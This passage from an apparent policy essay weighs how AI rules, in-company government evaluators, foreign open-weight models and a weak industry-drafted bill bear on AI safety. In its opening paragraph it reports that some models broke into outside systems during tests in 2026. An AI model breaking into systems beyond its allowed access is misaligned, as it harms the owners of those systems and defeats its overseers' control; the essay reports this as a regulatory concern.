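Rules about release also come too late for some accidents. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, and some lawyers argue that the EU law's exemption for research covers such tests. The government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could notice problems earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has already given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

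Foreign developers are harder to influence. The US and the EU can keep a company's products out of their markets, but neither can easily stop a company elsewhere from publishing a model that anyone can download. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call. This gap is serious for misuse, because a single capable and permissive model may be enough to enable it.

A weak law might also make a stronger one less likely. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could forestall tougher regulation later. This could happen if Congress treated the problem as solved, even if no developer cut its effort as the creator does in Laufer and colleagues' model.
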